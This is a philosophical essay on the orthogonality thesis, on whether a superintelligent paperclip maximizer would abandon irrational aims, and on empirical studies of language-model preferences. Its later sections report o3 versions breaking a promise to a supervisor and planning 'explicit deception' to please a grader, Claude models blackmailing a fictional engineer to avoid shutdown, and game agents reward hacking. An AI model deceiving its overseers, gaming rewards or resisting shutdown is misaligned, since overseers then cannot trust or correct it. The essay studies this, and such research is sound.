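Suppose the objectivist is right that the paperclip maximizer is irrational because it ignores the suffering it causes. People whose city stands on ore the machine could use still need to know whether it will stop. The verdict helps them predict this only if intelligent agents tend to give up irrational aims, which is a separate claim about how minds work.

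### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He left rationality out of it because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine with terrible values can still be very powerful.

Someone might object that knowing what is good moves people to pursue it, so a clever enough machine would be moved too. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone. But Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have moral beliefs that motivate it, but a stronger desire for paperclips. It might be brilliant at planning but lack some further ability needed to form moral beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world towards paperclips.

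*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference Arbital, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that at least one possible design for a mind pursues paperclips intelligently. The strong version adds that this mind needn't be twisted or handicapped in any way. To support the strong version, the entry gives the example of aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without being offered a fortune.

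Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is would achieve little, and an agent that wants above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

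He argues mainly by listing what anyone who denies this has to believe. Suppose no efficient agent could have some goal G. Then a society that badly wanted to build such an agent would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No pattern of rewards could train one, and no environment could make one evolve. The society couldn't even achieve G by its own efforts. If G is making as many paperclips as possible, this last claim is very hard to believe.

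Even if Armstrong is right that paperclip maximizers are possible, it doesn't follow that they are likely. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be possible without being easy to build, and Armstrong says that his arguments don't prove we could build an agent with every such goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis a similarly modest reading, roughly that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

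### From "irrational" to "it will stop"

To turn the verdict into a prediction, an objector needs an argument like this:

1. Caring only about paperclips is irrational.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would see that it is irrational.
3. A machine that saw this would drop the aim.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would not go on caring only about paperclips.

An objectivist who has established step 1 still has to defend the next two.

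Some moral realists defend step 2 by arguing that a machine able to take over the world would have to reason well about almost everything, including things nobody can see or touch, such as numbers. It would be odd, they argue, if it could discover truths about these but not that agony is bad. Evolution gave us general powers of reasoning because they helped our ancestors to breed, and we have since used them to work out that it makes no sense to ignore pain on future Tuesdays. Training a machine for other purposes might likewise give it the ability to discover such truths.

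But the paperclip maximizer has a good reason to correct a mistake about arithmetic, since it would order the wrong amount of wire if it thought that 2 + 2 = 5. Thinking that agony doesn't matter wouldn't lose it a single paperclip. Removing contradictions from its views may not correct that mistake either, if Chappell is right that mistaken views about value can be as coherent as the correct one. The machine might still come to see that agony is bad, but the realist needs to explain what kind of reasoning would lead it to that conclusion.

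The same realists defend step 3 by pointing out that people overcome desires that evolution gave them. Developers train machines rather than writing desires into them line by line, so a machine's desires might also be open to change. If the machine ever felt pleasure, it might realize that pleasure was worth more than paperclips.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why the maximizer might keep its goal even after thinking about it. Suppose it considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always judge switching to be a bad idea.

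In one of his exceptions, a more powerful machine captures the maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its final goal. In return, the captor will look after a heap of paperclips as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, 10¹⁷ in all. The maximizer agrees because this leads to more paperclips, so it changes its final goal without ever seeing anything wrong with the old one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore separates the claim that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment from the weaker claim that the two are compatible in some environment.

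The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't look beyond its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that could do this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, only a machine that wanted to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have such a stable goal, which the objector doubts. We can define the maximizer as an agent that won't change its mind for moral reasons, but the definition gives us no reason to expect that anyone could build one.

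### Could it ask whether paperclips are worth it?

Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that people who fear such machines use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that a superintelligent machine could escape our control, they mean more of the general intelligence that humans have. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean skill at reaching a goal that someone has already set.

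A chess program has this skill but threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game, notice that someone might switch it off, and plan accordingly. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this couldn't also question whether winning was worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but supposedly can't work out that some things are more important than Go. They think this limit is arbitrary.

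Häggström replies that the machine can consider both thoughts, but intelligence also helps it reject false ones. Whether it would accept that some things are more important than Go depends on what "important" means. If it means "important for my goal", the claim is false for this machine. If it means something like "better at reducing suffering", the machine can agree and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering. Häggström accepts that most of his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to act on, but he doubts that all of these conditions hold.

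Müller and Cannon seem right that a machine capable of taking over the world could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. But step 3 also requires the answer to change the machine's goal. They point out that humans sometimes revise their goals and act accordingly, and that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could do so. This shows that some minds can revise their goals in this way, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible minds don't.

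### Knowing without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and have no desire to do what those papers recommend.

Moral internalists seem to deny this. On a strong version of their view, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If both views are true and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it would apparently have to be motivated to act morally.

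Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor might give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. Most internalists accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to do what he recommends. They can likewise say that a machine isn't making a sincere moral judgment if it says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, though that wouldn't protect anyone from the machine.

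As Arbital points out, a paperclip maximizer would be no less powerful if we defined "intelligent" to exclude anything with an unreasonable goal.

A better objection is that minds that understand morality do in fact tend to care about it. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together. If Railton is right, most superintelligent machines might be decent, though exceptions are possible. But a subjectivist could make this objection too, because it doesn't rely on the maximizer being irrational.

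According to Dung, refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues for something like this. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But a paperclip maximizer has needs too, and it would learn about electricity because its factories run on it. The argument gives some reason to think that learning requires goals, but it doesn't show that an agent whose final goal is paperclips couldn't learn.

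### What do clever eccentrics prove?

Armstrong opens his paper by noting that brilliant scientists have ranged from humanitarians such as Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with home-made bombs. He later argues that if we can build human-level machines at all, we could build one with any goal that even one human being has ever had, however bizarre.

The eccentrics philosophers imagine are weaker evidence about how minds work than Kaczynski is. The ideally coherent Caligula is clever and consistent only because we stipulate that he is, so we can't learn from him how minds work. Real people with terrible aims do provide some evidence, but they usually also want many ordinary things.

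Suppose we found a real man who was clever and coherent and wanted only to torture people. He would show that a human can be clever without having good aims, which would refute the claim that intelligence always brings good aims. But he wouldn't show that the same is possible in every kind of mind, or at levels of intelligence far above his. Perhaps someone a thousand times cleverer would lose interest in torture.

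He would be equally good evidence if he were irrational. If the objectivist is right that he is ignoring his victims' pain, then his cleverness has not stopped him from ignoring it. An objectivist who believes such people exist should therefore be less confident that intelligence would correct a machine's aims.

People who grow out of their obsessions, such as a grass-counter who gets tired of counting grass, are also an uncertain guide to a machine whose final goal is clear and fixed. Häggström suggests that humans change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want, so they try one thing after another. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which we don't give up when we change careers.

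To get from human goals to paperclips, Armstrong imagines a machine modelled on a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries but doesn't want to meet the people she saves. He then replaces "saving lives" with "maximizing the number of paperclips". He admits this is more speculative. It assumes we could remove a goal from a mind and put in another without damaging the rest, which someone like Railton would dispute.

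### Does training produce a single alien end?

Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a high score. Developers can choose almost any way of scoring, and some game-playing systems have collected points by going in circles forever instead of playing the game properly. But Dung leaves open whether any way of scoring could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Language models have much broader abilities than these game players, and they learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

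A language model would need consistent preferences to resemble either the coherent eccentric or the maximizer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered seven models pairs of outcomes and fitted a single ranking to each model's choices in each of four areas, such as animals and policy. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between investments are rarely circular, but that they break the rule that the relative appeal of two options shouldn't depend on what else is on offer.

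Moral choices look less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), no model had transitive preferences across all 12 sets of scenarios, which varied in severity and order of presentation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that such inconsistencies are not just random noise, and that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. But the first paper found little evidence that models base their moral choices on several consistent rankings, so the cause of the inconsistency is unclear.

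Even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't show that a model has a single goal, because an agent can care about hundreds of things and still rank outcomes consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, so these rankings may not predict what a model will work for.

If training produces a single alien end, it is more likely to be reward than paperclips. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that aims for reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. So the researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training,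 and trained copies of each on invented documents in which the two aims conflicted. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
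| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In one transcript the researchers selected, it described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out. This is some evidence against step 3, but only if the model recognized that it was doing wrong and wasn't just producing the words.

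The late version still isn't a reward maximizer. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the situation, so a model might reason about its grader when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. Their test can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. The upward trend also comes from a single training run, and it was much clearer on some coding tasks than on others.

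In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the orthogonality thesis might be false because powerful systems can't have some goals, including ours. According to the entry, this could happen if developers can train reliably only for goals about a system's own inputs, such as reward. We would then be in more danger than if the thesis were true.

Other evidence suggests that language models get many of their traits from people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, not tasks in which they acted on their own. The researchers think the models therefore fell back on what they had learned from human writing, including science fiction, about how an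 AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, a Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

Training a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar stories reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training a model to advise *people* about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on a set of stories 28 times larger, and the improvement carried over better to a wider range of tests.

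The developers chose the moral reasons and trained the model to give them, so this experiment doesn't show that a model would find such reasons by thinking harder about its goals. A realist might still take the result as a sign that understanding moral reasons improves behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical final alignment training, depending on which documents about their intended values they trained on beforehand.

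Today's language models don't closely resemble either the coherent eccentric or the paperclip maximizer. Their preferences are too inconsistent for the coherent eccentric. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model can even give different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. There is also no good evidence that these models have only one final end, as the maximizer does. The characters they play come largely from human writing, so they are more like ordinary people than like the maximizer, though much less settled. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning, which could bring future models somewhat closer to having a single alien end.
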